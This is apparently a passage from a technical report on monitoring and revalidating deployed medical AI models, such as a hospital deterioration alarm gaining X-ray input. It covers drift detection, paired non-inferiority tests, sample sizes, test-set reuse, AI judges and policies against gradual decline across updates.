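A test with a 5% false-warning rate is reasonable if the hospital runs it once. If it runs an independent test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The hospital could make each test stricter, but simple corrections like this also make real problems harder to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that a hospital can check after every patient. It requires outcomes for at least some patients, though they can arrive late. Let U be an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the original tests, L_t a lower bound on the average error rate for the first t patients after release, and ε the increase that the hospital is willing to tolerate. The hospital issues a warning when

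L_t > U + ε

The lower bound is looser than an ordinary one so that it holds at all times at once. If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the probability of ever issuing a warning is at most δ, even if the inputs shift. The hospital sets δ in advance.

This protection makes the test slower. In the researchers' simulation, a test set of 1,000 cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. If the alarm had a measured error of 10% and the hospital tolerated an increase of 5 points, the lower bound would have to exceed 17.5%. The average also includes all earlier patients, so if the error rate were 10% for the first 1,000 patients and then jumped to 30%, the average would take another 600 patients to reach 17.5%, even with no allowance for uncertainty. One remedy is to start a new test at every time point and respond to the first warning from any of them. False warnings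 then become inevitable in the long run, but the first takes at least 1/δ patients to occur on average.

More recent work tries to reduce the need for outcomes or the delay before a warning. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a test that limits false warnings using inputs alone, which can work only if the link between inputs and errors is stable enough. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that also tracks the average error since release, and aims to give correct warnings sooner while limiting false ones.

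### Building a baseline for a new modality

All these comparisons need reference data. When the manufacturer adds X-rays to the alarm, it has years of vital signs but may have no X-rays from the hospital in the form that the alarm will receive. It can build a baseline through silent running, in which the new version processes live patient data but staff see only the old version's output.

Silent running lets the manufacturer compare both versions on the same patients. It also makes the new version's alarms easier to check against patient outcomes than they would be in live use. When staff act on an alarm, they may prevent the deterioration it predicted, which makes a correct alarm look false. During silent running, the new version can't influence treatment, although the old one still does.

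A good baseline for the alarm would include the make of X-ray machine, the age of each image, a numerical summary of the image, the new version's output and the share of patients who have an X-ray at all. A drop in that share can reduce the number of patients the alarm catches even if every image looks normal, as in the earlier ward example. The share is also easy to monitor. If 300 of 1,000 patients have an X-ray one month and 240 of 1,000 the next, the difference is about three standard errors.

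Changes in the images themselves take longer to detect. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) simulated an increase in the proportion of men among patients with chest X-rays. With 4,000 images in each group, the detector gave a clear signal once the increase reached 40%, but with 500 it never gave one. A ward that produces 300 X-rays a month would need more than a year to collect 4,000 for the baseline and another year to collect as many for comparison. For the first few months, it can realistically detect only large changes.

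The silent period may also be unrepresentative. A baseline from winter will contain more pneumonia than one from summer, and doctors may order more X-rays once they know the alarm uses them. The hospital should therefore collect a second baseline after the new version goes live, but keep the first. If it replaced its reference data every month, a slow change could continue for years without triggering a warning.

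### What monitoring has found in hospitals

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how the Google mammography system from the first section ran silently at 12 British sites in two screening services. The researchers had set its threshold using older images and couldn't yet know which women had cancers that screening had missed. They therefore compared how often the system and the first human reader would recall a woman for more tests, and aimed for a difference of no more than 2 percentage points. After about two weeks, the system's recall rates at the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human readers. After the researchers changed the threshold, the system's rates were 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the readers at both services, so only the first service met the target.

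The system still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, so the problem was mainly the threshold. In the older data, it had already recalled 10.9% of women on one manufacturer's newer machine, compared with 6.3% on its older model. But the newer machine supplied only 4,692 of these 82,532 mammograms, so the combined rate was 6.6%, and anyone who monitored only the total would have missed the difference. In a simulation with breast cancer images, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) likewise found that monitoring each site separately detected changes better than pooling the sites. Separate monitoring improved a score that penalises both missed changes and false warnings, with gains of 1.4% to 10.3%.

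A change in how often doctors order a test can matter more than a change in the test itself. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks, using past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, the number of orders for two other blood tests had changed. The detector found both changes, and after each one the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. Detection also depended on the length of the comparison period. The detector found no shift over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with 14-day windows it found one in April 2020.

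Kore and colleagues studied the same period with 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. Their detector, which combined image summaries with the model's outputs, responded to the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay. The model's average AUROC for 14 findings hardly changed. The shift may have been harmless for those findings, but a stable average can't show whether the model was useful for patients with COVID-19.

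Some of the most useful checks are simple. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together process more than 10,000 runs a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff there receive an alert whenever a new scanner model appears, and that they count each algorithm's weekly runs. One count fell to zero because someone had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. A similar fault would be harder to notice in the hospital alarm, because the alarm would continue to work from vital signs alone. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, detected a shift in the results of one blood test, LDH, by monitoring individual inputs.

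False warnings are harder to assess. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts. The system flagged 78 of 898 images at one trust as unusual, and about nine in ten of these had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning. But the researchers set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images, so the method would have flagged almost a tenth of them whatever their quality.

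The same study tracked how often each product reported each finding, using a chart that adds up evidence over time. Let p be the expected probability of a positive result, given the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the standard version of this chart adds log(2/(1 + p)) for each positive result and log(1/(1 + p)) for each negative one. If p is 0.1, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The researchers set each chart's limit to give a false-warning rate of about 5%, with separate charts for increases and decreases. Four charts crossed their limits. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four warnings. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some warnings may be due to chance. They also lost the second trust's input and output data because the system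 deleted it after 30 days.

### When a warning should lead to a new test

A revalidation trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to test or assess the model again. A small p-value makes a poor trigger, because with enough data even a trivial change produces one. With 100,000 patients in each group, a rise in the share of women from 50% to 51% is more than four standard errors, but it would probably make no difference to the alarm. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend a second test after a shift in the data, which asks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ:

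M_old − M_new > τ

Here M is a measure such as the share of deteriorating patients that the alarm catches, and τ is the largest drop that doctors consider acceptable.

The second test needs outcomes, but the hospital can start with a small sample. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model on the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently labels as new. If the model does well even on those, the shift is probably harmless. In their experiments, this required labelling only 0.1% to 1% as many cases as the full sample. This check works only for changes visible in the inputs, so the hospital should also check a random sample from time to time.

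Some events justify retesting a model before any statistics are available. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals record the characteristics of their inputs when they accept a model and re-evaluate it after relevant changes. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends comprehensive revalidation for a new model of slide scanner and a more limited check when a scanner is replaced with another of the same model. It also suggests running some slides through both the old and new systems to compare the results. This comparison is harder with X-rays because a second image exposes the patient to more radiation.

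A plan for the hospital alarm might include the following triggers. The limits are examples, and the manufacturer would have to set the actual limits before release.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model of X-ray machine | Test the alarm on its images before using them for live patients |
| Replacement machine of the same model | Compare image quality using a test object, then compare outputs for similar patients |
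| Share of patients with an X-ray moves by more than 5 percentage points | Find the cause and recalculate the detection rate with and without X-rays |
| Input warnings in two successive fortnights | Check outcomes for the most unusual patients and for a random sample |
| Lower bound on the error rate exceeds the limit | Return to the old version and repeat the full validation |

This approach is much weaker for a chatbot that accepts images. The detectors look for changes in a whole batch of inputs, and Rabanser and colleagues say their method is not a defence against worst-case attacks. When a simulated change affected only 10% of the images, their best method detected it about half the time when given 1,000 images. A picture designed to get past a chatbot's refusals might be only one of a million images. The developer therefore has to check individual requests as well, and should retest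 the refusals after finding even one picture that works.

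## Testing the updated model against the old one

Adding a modality is reason enough to test a model again, even if the monitoring system has given no warning. The developer needs to know whether the new version works at least as well as the old one for people who already rely on the model, and how well it handles inputs that the old version never received. The table gives a test plan for the hospital alarm and for a chatbot that gains image input.

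| Test | Hospital alarm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the old tests unchanged | Original validation records, with vital signs only | Original text tests, with harmful and harmless requests |
| Test each realistic combination of inputs | Vital signs with a recent X-ray, an old X-ray or none; one vital sign missing | Text alone, an image alone, both, several images |
| Remove or swap one input at a time | No X-ray; another patient's X-ray | No image; an unrelated image |
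| Test the groups that might gain or lose | Patients with and without X-rays, by age, sex and X-ray machine | Each language and subject; users who never send images |
| Repeat the safety tests in the new modality | Unreadable X-rays; X-rays that contradict the vital signs | Harmful requests in images; harmless parts that are dangerous together; sensitive but harmless questions |

When the developer repeats the old tests, the cases, instructions, thresholds and scoring should stay the same, so that any difference comes from the model. If the old weights are frozen, the outputs on old inputs should match exactly, and a mismatch points to a software fault. If the weights have changed, the developer should also list every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because a group's average can stay the same while some correct answers become wrong (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026,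 *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*). For the alarm, repeating the old tests can reveal damage but can't predict the detection rate on today's ward, because a blank X-ray input now means that no doctor ordered one.

If there are too many combinations of inputs to test them all, the developer can count how often each one occurs, test the common ones, and use the old version for patients with rare combinations.

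The old version of the chatbot has no results for harmful requests in images, so the safety tests need a different baseline. The developer can write out each image request as text, give the text to the old version, and give the image to the new one. If the old version refuses a request and the new one answers it, that counts as a safety regression, whatever the cause.

### Checking whether the new input matters

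A good score on questions with images doesn't prove that the model used the images. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, without seeing the images. The effect of removing images varies between tests. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), it lowered GPT-5's score on one set of medical questions from 80.9% to 67.6%, while scores on another set stayed fairly stable. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) runs each question with image and text, with the image alone, with the text alone, and with only the answer options. A question that a model answers correctly from the options alone is a poor measure of how well the model uses either input.

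Swapping an input can reveal more than removing it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight AI systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a certain finding was present. They then kept the question and substituted another patient's X-ray, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite one. Among questions a system had first answered correctly, they calculated

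effect of the image = share of answers changed (opposite X-ray) − share changed (same-answer X-ray)

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite correct answer, and 25.7% when the replacement had the same correct answer, a difference of 22.7 points. For Mistral-Small-4, the figures were 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers varied with the image but depended little on what the image showed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. On the full set of 2,548 questions, a language model that received no images scored 55.3%, higher than both Mistral-Small-4 and LLaVA-Med-7B.

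When the researchers replaced the X-ray with another X-ray showing the opposite, the three multimodal models that did use X-rays kept about half of their correct answers. When the replacement was random noise or a photograph of a cat, the same models either answered no or declined to answer. A developer who ran only the second test might wrongly conclude that every positive answer depended on the X-ray.

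To test the alarm, the manufacturer could swap X-rays between patients who deteriorated and patients with similar vital signs who did not. The predicted risk should move toward the level the new X-ray suggests, but not all the way, because the vital signs are evidence too. The manufacturer should also test the alarm with old inputs removed. In *IMCBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations about skin images, withholding the patient's history lowered safety scores by an average of 0.23 on a five-point scale, more than withholding the image did.

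### Comparing both versions on the same cases

The most efficient way to compare two versions is to run both on the same cases. For each patient, the old alarm receives the vital signs, and the new one receives the vital signs plus any X-ray. Any difference in their detection rates comes only from patients whom one version catches and the other misses.

This invented example has 314 patients who deteriorated.

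| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 240 | 17 |
| Old version misses | 14 | 43 |

Let n be the number of patients who deteriorated, u the number that only the new version catches, and w the number that only the old version catches. The difference in detection rates and its standard error are

D = (u − w) / n

SE = √(u + w − (u − w)²/n) / n

Here D is (14 − 17)/314, or −1.0 points, and SE is 1.8 points.

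A non-inferiority test asks whether the new version is worse by less than a fixed margin δ, the largest loss that doctors would accept. The developer must set δ before seeing the results. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the new version passes if

D − 1.96 · SE > −δ

The lower limit in the example is −1.0 − 3.5, which comes to about −4.4 points when calculated from the unrounded values. With a margin of 5 points, the new version passes, even though it caught three fewer patients.

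If the disagreements had split 12 to 19 instead of 14 to 17, D would be −2.2 points and the lower limit −5.7, so the new version would fail. An ordinary test would still find no significant difference between the versions. Treating that as proof of safety is a serious mistake, because a small or noisy test is more likely to find no difference. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated an update that harmed one of 32 groups by slightly more than the permitted margin, with 512 cases per group. A rule that approved any update unless there was significant evidence of harm approved this one 99.7% of the time. A non-inferiority test approved it 2.6% of the time.

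The new version must also not produce many more false alarms, so the manufacturer needs a second test on patients who did not deteriorate. Approval should require the new version to pass both tests, each at the 2.5% level. Running two tests requires no further correction, because an unacceptable version would fail to meet at least one of the two standards and would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* (Shan, Amei and Young, 2015) instead uses two error rates that multiply to 5%, which makes each about 22%. A version with far fewer false alarms but an unacceptable detection rate could then pass about 22% of the time.

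The same study shows that the usual approximate formulas are unreliable in small samples. With 50 patients who had the disease, 50 who didn't, and margins of 5 points, the approximate method wrongly approved a version at the margin 8.2% of the time instead of 5%. Exact methods, which add up the probabilities of all possible results, stayed below 5%. The formulas above also assume that cases are independent. If some patients contribute several hospital stays, the developer needs a formula that accounts for this, such as the one in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026).

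### How many cases the test needs

The required number of positive cases, meaning patients who deteriorate, depends on the margin δ and on ψ, the share of those patients on whom the versions disagree. If the versions are truly equally good,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ψ / δ²

where 1.96 corresponds to the one-sided error of 2.5% and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that an equally good version passes. With a margin of 5 points and disagreement on 10% of positive cases, n is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or about 314. If one patient in ten deteriorates, the hospital needs about 3,140 patients.

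Testing the versions on two separate groups of patients takes far more. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives the standard formula, which for equally good versions with detection rate p becomes

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

If both versions catch 80%, this is 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,004 positive cases in each group. The paired design needs less than a sixth of the total because most of the variation between patients cancels out. It no longer cancels out if the versions' errors are unrelated. Disagreement then reaches 32%, the upper limit according to a formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, and the paired test also needs about 1,004 cases.

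A disagreement rate of 10% may be too low an estimate for a model with a new modality. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) reports that two models of the same design but with different inputs had only 64.8% concordance in identifying high-risk patients. At 20% disagreement, the alarm would need 628 positive cases.

The required sample size also depends on the assumption that the two versions perform equally well. If the new version is really 1 point worse, the test needs about 490 positive cases, and if it is 1 point better, about 218. Stricter calculation methods require more cases. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* gives a sample size of 350 patients for the same margin, disagreement, error rate and power.

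Widening the margin is the easiest way to reduce the number of positive cases needed. At 10 points, 79 would be enough. Margins that wide are common in medicine. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found an average of 8 points, with the middle half between 3 and 10. But a 10-point margin would let the updated alarm miss ten more of every 100 deteriorating patients, and a later update could add further misses.

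Testing each group separately requires much more data. In the earlier ward example, only 30 of every 1,000 patients deteriorated without having had an X-ray, so the hospital would need records from about 10,500 patients to collect 314 such cases. If the alarm must pass in five groups and has an independent 80% chance in each, its chance of passing in all five is only 33%. Raising the chance of passing in all five to 80% would take about 540 positive cases per group.

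Zhang, Wu and Qian had this problem with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images of each digit, and every proposed update failed, including some that were more accurate on average than the old model. When an update fails, their procedure keeps the old model. This is safe, but a hospital with little data may never be able to approve a good update.

A developer may also want to know whether the update widened the gap between two groups, such as men and women. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) compare the gap in the new version with the gap in the frozen old version on the same cases. They found that the reliability of the confidence intervals depended on how the auditor constructed them. The gap can also narrow because the better-served group does worse, so a narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement.

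### Fibresolve, a diagnostic program that gained patient data

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause. Its maker, IMVARIA, updated it under a change plan that the FDA had authorised with the original product. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

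Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 combines version 1's network with a new one that takes the CT scan and the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If the added data are missing, the program uses version 1 alone.

The update added a modality, since version 1 took only images and the new inputs are numbers and facts about the patient, which the paper calls "additional input modalities". But a modality with three values is about as easy to check as a new field, so the study is weak evidence about adding images or sound.

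Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program does not flag.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

On the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5% and specificity from 82.5% to 84.5%.

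Version 2 passed the non-inferiority test, which had a margin of 10 points. That margin was generous, because it would have allowed sensitivity to fall from 41% to 31%, equivalent to losing about a quarter of the patients version 1 detected. But version 2 would also have passed with a 5-point margin, since the lower limits were −1.2 and −0.5.

The study also reports a McNemar test, which compares paired yes-or-no results, with a p-value of 1.00. The test compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both, so it did not measure accuracy. According to the published totals, version 2 classified 228 patients correctly and version 1 classified 222 correctly. They disagreed on ten patients, so version 2 must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. With so few disagreements, chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.11).

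It is unclear whether the new inputs caused the difference. The new network also analyses the CT scan, and the study includes no version of it without the patient data. In patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

The fallback is the best part of the design. The 29 patients with no lung capacity measurement received the same result as before, so the update couldn't make them worse off. The same arrangement was suggested earlier for alarm patients without an X-ray. Only eight of the 29 had the disease, which is too few to measure how well the fallback works.

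### What old test sets cannot show

Data from the same 300 patients had supported Fibresolve's original authorisation, so the comparison is not an independent validation. The comparison was possible only because most of the patients' records already included lung capacity. The alarm's old records contain no X-rays, so they don't allow a full comparison like this.

Reusing a test set also makes it less trustworthy, because developers learn which changes raise the score. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a group that included FDA staff, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). Every change made the model worse, but at least one change passed in 75% of runs when each was given an ordinary test. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

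That simulated developer was deliberately exploiting the test set, and ordinary reuse may do much less damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing their settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Choosing them on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 main comparisons the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

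Even slight inflation of a score matters when the claimed improvement is small. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined a rule that accepts any update that scores better than the old model on the data used to choose it. Depending on the collection of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on separate data. The share was 38% to 64% for updates with apparent gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for those with gains above 2 points. Choosing and judging each update on different parts of the data, and requiring the lower limit of the gain to exceed a minimum, reduced the overall share to 1.7% or less.

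One drawback of a large test matrix is that its detailed results make the test data riskier to reuse. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. An attacker that saw task-by-task results for the leading submissions came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it saw only new record scores. The study does not show how often ordinary developers would cause the same problem by accident.

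A manufacturer can avoid most of this by keeping two test sets. Engineers can use the first freely and see every result. They have no access to the second until they have chosen a single final version, and then they learn only whether that version passed. If it fails, the old version stays in use and the next attempt needs new cases. When new cases are too scarce, Feng and colleagues' methods allow some reuse of old cases by reporting only pass or fail and dividing the permitted error rate among the tests.

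For chatbots, the test questions may already be in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have not been fine-tuned, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving those questions zero credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. An updated model trained on newer web data could therefore appear better only because its training data contained more of the test.

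The correct answers in a test set can become outdated. Fibresolve's cases date from 2005 to 2018, and new international guidelines on diagnosing the disease appeared in 2018 and 2022, so some of the diagnoses might be different today. Outdated answers can lower a better model's score. If an old blood test missed mild heart damage and the new version detects it, the detection counts as a false alarm. Doctors should review a sample of old cases by current standards, without seeing either version's output, and the developer should then score both versions again.

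### Old X-rays and artificial ones

Archived X-rays exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them, which can bias the test in the way described earlier. The X-rays may also come from machines that the hospital no longer uses. If the correct answers come from the radiologists' reports on the same X-rays, the test measures agreement with those reports and can't show whether the radiologists were right.

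Artificial X-rays could fill every gap, but they can't show how much real X-rays would help. If a program generates an X-ray x₂ from the vital signs x₁ alone, the image contains no further information about the outcome y:

p(y | x₁, x₂) = p(y | x₁)

If the program also uses the outcome, its designers determine how informative the image is. Whether or not it does, the test can't measure the benefit in real patients. The results with noise and cat pictures in Lotfinia and colleagues' study also show that models can respond quite differently to artificial inputs than to real ones.

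Artificial inputs are better suited to finding faults, because a manufacturer can create blurred X-rays, mismatched patients and contradictory readings that would take years to collect. To estimate the detection rate on the ward, it should combine archive cases with a period of silent running, which includes patients the archives leave out.

### AI judges as graders

Developers often use another language model to grade a chatbot's answers, as many of the studies of harmful answers did. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, collect evidence that these model judges miss important errors. In an evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, model judges limited to pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe. In another study, model judges were good at detecting false additions to a medical note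 but barely better than chance at detecting missing facts.

An unreliable judge makes a worse model look closer to the old one. If the judge flags a share s of unsafe answers and correctly passes a share t of safe ones, then

measured difference = (s + t − 1) × true difference

With s = 0.6 and t = 0.98, a rise of 5 points in unsafe answers would be measured as 2.9 points, which could fall below a 3-point margin. The formula also holds only if the judge is equally reliable on both versions. If the new version leaves out warnings more often, the judge may not detect the change at all.

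Using several judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can share blind spots. In the children's care evaluation, panels of judges agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did. A judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. In an audit of three programs that write medical notes, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

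The problem gets worse when developers also use the judge to choose the update. In one study, a new instruction to a medical model cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and by 13.1 according to another. The instruction also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend a final comparison on sealed cases, with assessors who had no part in choosing the update and don't know which version wrote each answer.

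Judges are still useful for sorting through thousands of answers, provided that clinicians also check a random sample of those that passed. Checking only the flagged answers would not reveal the unsafe ones that a judge missed. If clinicians find no unsafe answers in a random sample of 300 that passed, the share of unsafe answers among all those that passed is probably below 1%.

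## Approving many updates in a row

A manufacturer may add X-rays to a hospital alarm's inputs this year, nurses' notes next year, and a new blood test the year after. If the non-inferiority test for each update compares the new version only with the one before, every version can pass while the alarm gets steadily worse. With a margin of 2 percentage points, five updates that each lose nearly 2 points would lower the detection rate from 80% to about 70%. Comparing every version with the original would keep the total permitted loss at 2 points.

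Larger tests don't prevent this decline. In the earlier example, with a 5-point margin and 314 patients who deteriorated, a version that is really 2.5 points worse passes about 29% of the time. With four times as many patients, it passes about 80% of the time, because a more precise test is more likely to confirm that the loss is within the margin.

Testing errors add up too. If five versions are all bad enough to deserve rejection, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Comparing each version with the original doesn't reduce this chance, so the manufacturer also needs to limit the total chance of error across all the tests.

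### Bio-creep

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software, where a company can issue updates far more quickly than new drugs. They call a new version f′ an acceptable replacement for f if it is not much worse on any measure and better on at least one:

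m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure k

m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k

Here m_k is a measure such as sensitivity or specificity, and ε_k is its margin.

Requiring each update to improve at least one measure doesn't prevent both from declining over several updates. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 80% and the margin is 5 points. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after both updates the software is worse on both measures than it was at the start.

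The researchers simulated six approval policies, with a margin of 5 points for both measures. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version in three of the simulations. In the first, the proposed versions slowly got worse in the alternating pattern just described. In the second, they improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. In the third, the developer retrained one model on a growing set of patient data.

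| Policy | What a new version must be acceptable against | Slow decline | Rise and fall | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Reset | Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Baseline | Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |
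| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Reset lost about 7 points in the slow-decline simulation, which the researchers had designed to cause bio-creep. Baseline prevented that loss but did badly when performance rose and fell across versions. It compares updates with the original version, which had a sensitivity of only 69.7% in that simulation, so it allowed the software to lose most of what it had gained.

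BAC (bad approval count) did well in both cases. It tests each proposed version on patient data that arrives after the proposal, so the developer can't have fitted the version to that data. It compares the version with every approved one, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Because of this fixed order, the whole series uses only one share of the error budget. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points, and a test's share becomes available again once it leaves the window. BABR, which limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, also enlarges the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

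A limit per window is weaker than a limit for the product's lifetime. Over the 200 time points of the slow decline, it would permit two or three bad approvals. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance, and suggested that experts carry out a full review every couple of years. Caution can also lower average performance when the updates are good. In the simulation with growing data, sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole period under BAC and 92.2% under blind approval, although both ended at about the same level.

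### When the data changes between updates

BAC's guarantee holds only if the population stays much the same, or at least the versions keep the same ranking. In a simulation with versions that were worse on average but better at certain times, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original. An alarm update that does well in flu season and badly in summer could cause the same mistake.

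Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, borrowed an approach from online learning in which each candidate version is an "expert" whose influence depends on its record. The method, L2A, starts with several approval strategies, ranging from blind approval to never making a prediction. Each strategy assigns weights to the candidate versions. After each batch of patients, L2A adjusts its trust in each strategy:

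new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

where λ sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two strategies start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.1 and 0.3. With λ = 1.6, the average value in Feng's simulations, the better strategy has 58% of the weight after one batch and 96% after ten.

Earlier methods of this kind guarantee only that the loss will not be much higher than that of the best sequence of candidate versions. If all the versions are poor, the predictions can be too. L2A can abstain from a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss of δ. It guarantees that its expected average loss stays below δ + ε, however poor the versions are, where ε is a margin chosen in advance.

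Even so, the guarantee doesn't make the software useful. In the simulations, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of 0.15, and the margin is 0.6 times the abstention loss, so the average loss can reach 0.24. A system that always abstained would average 0.15, well within the bound. The average can also stay within the bound despite a bad month, and a single loss figure can't limit missed patients and false alarms separately.

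The bound holds only if the data changes by a limited amount at each step and the hospital obtains correct outcomes for a representative sample. Refusing all updates also has risks. In one test, a model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews was trained on reviews from January 2008 and never updated. Its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. On intensive care records, where the drift was slower, L2A kept the average loss at about 0.08. Blind approval did slightly better, at 0.075, because the retrained models happened to be good.

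### An error budget for a product's whole life

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) offers a guarantee with no time limit, but for a narrower problem. Its "AI analysts" are agents that examine a dataset and make a decision, such as whether a generic drug delivers its active substance the way the original does. The guarantee limits false positives, such as declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not.

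Before each update takes effect, a validator freezes the new version, simulates fresh datasets in which the correct answer is known to be no, and runs the version on them. For each scenario, such as a given number of volunteers and dropout rate, the validator calculates an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate. The version goes into use only if every bound is low enough. For a target rate of 5%, the researchers set the limit at 4.52% to allow for a 0.5% chance that a bad version ever passes.

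The chance stays at 0.5% because each attempt gets a smaller share of the error budget. Update number r gets

δ_r = (δ − δ₀) · 6 / (π² r²)

where δ is the total budget and δ₀ is a part reserved for checking a standard reference analysis. The shares add up to δ − δ₀ even over infinitely many updates. Failed attempts use up their shares too, so a developer can't keep resubmitting until a bad version gets lucky. With a fixed 95% confidence level for each update, the risk of a wrong approval could pass one half after 14 updates.

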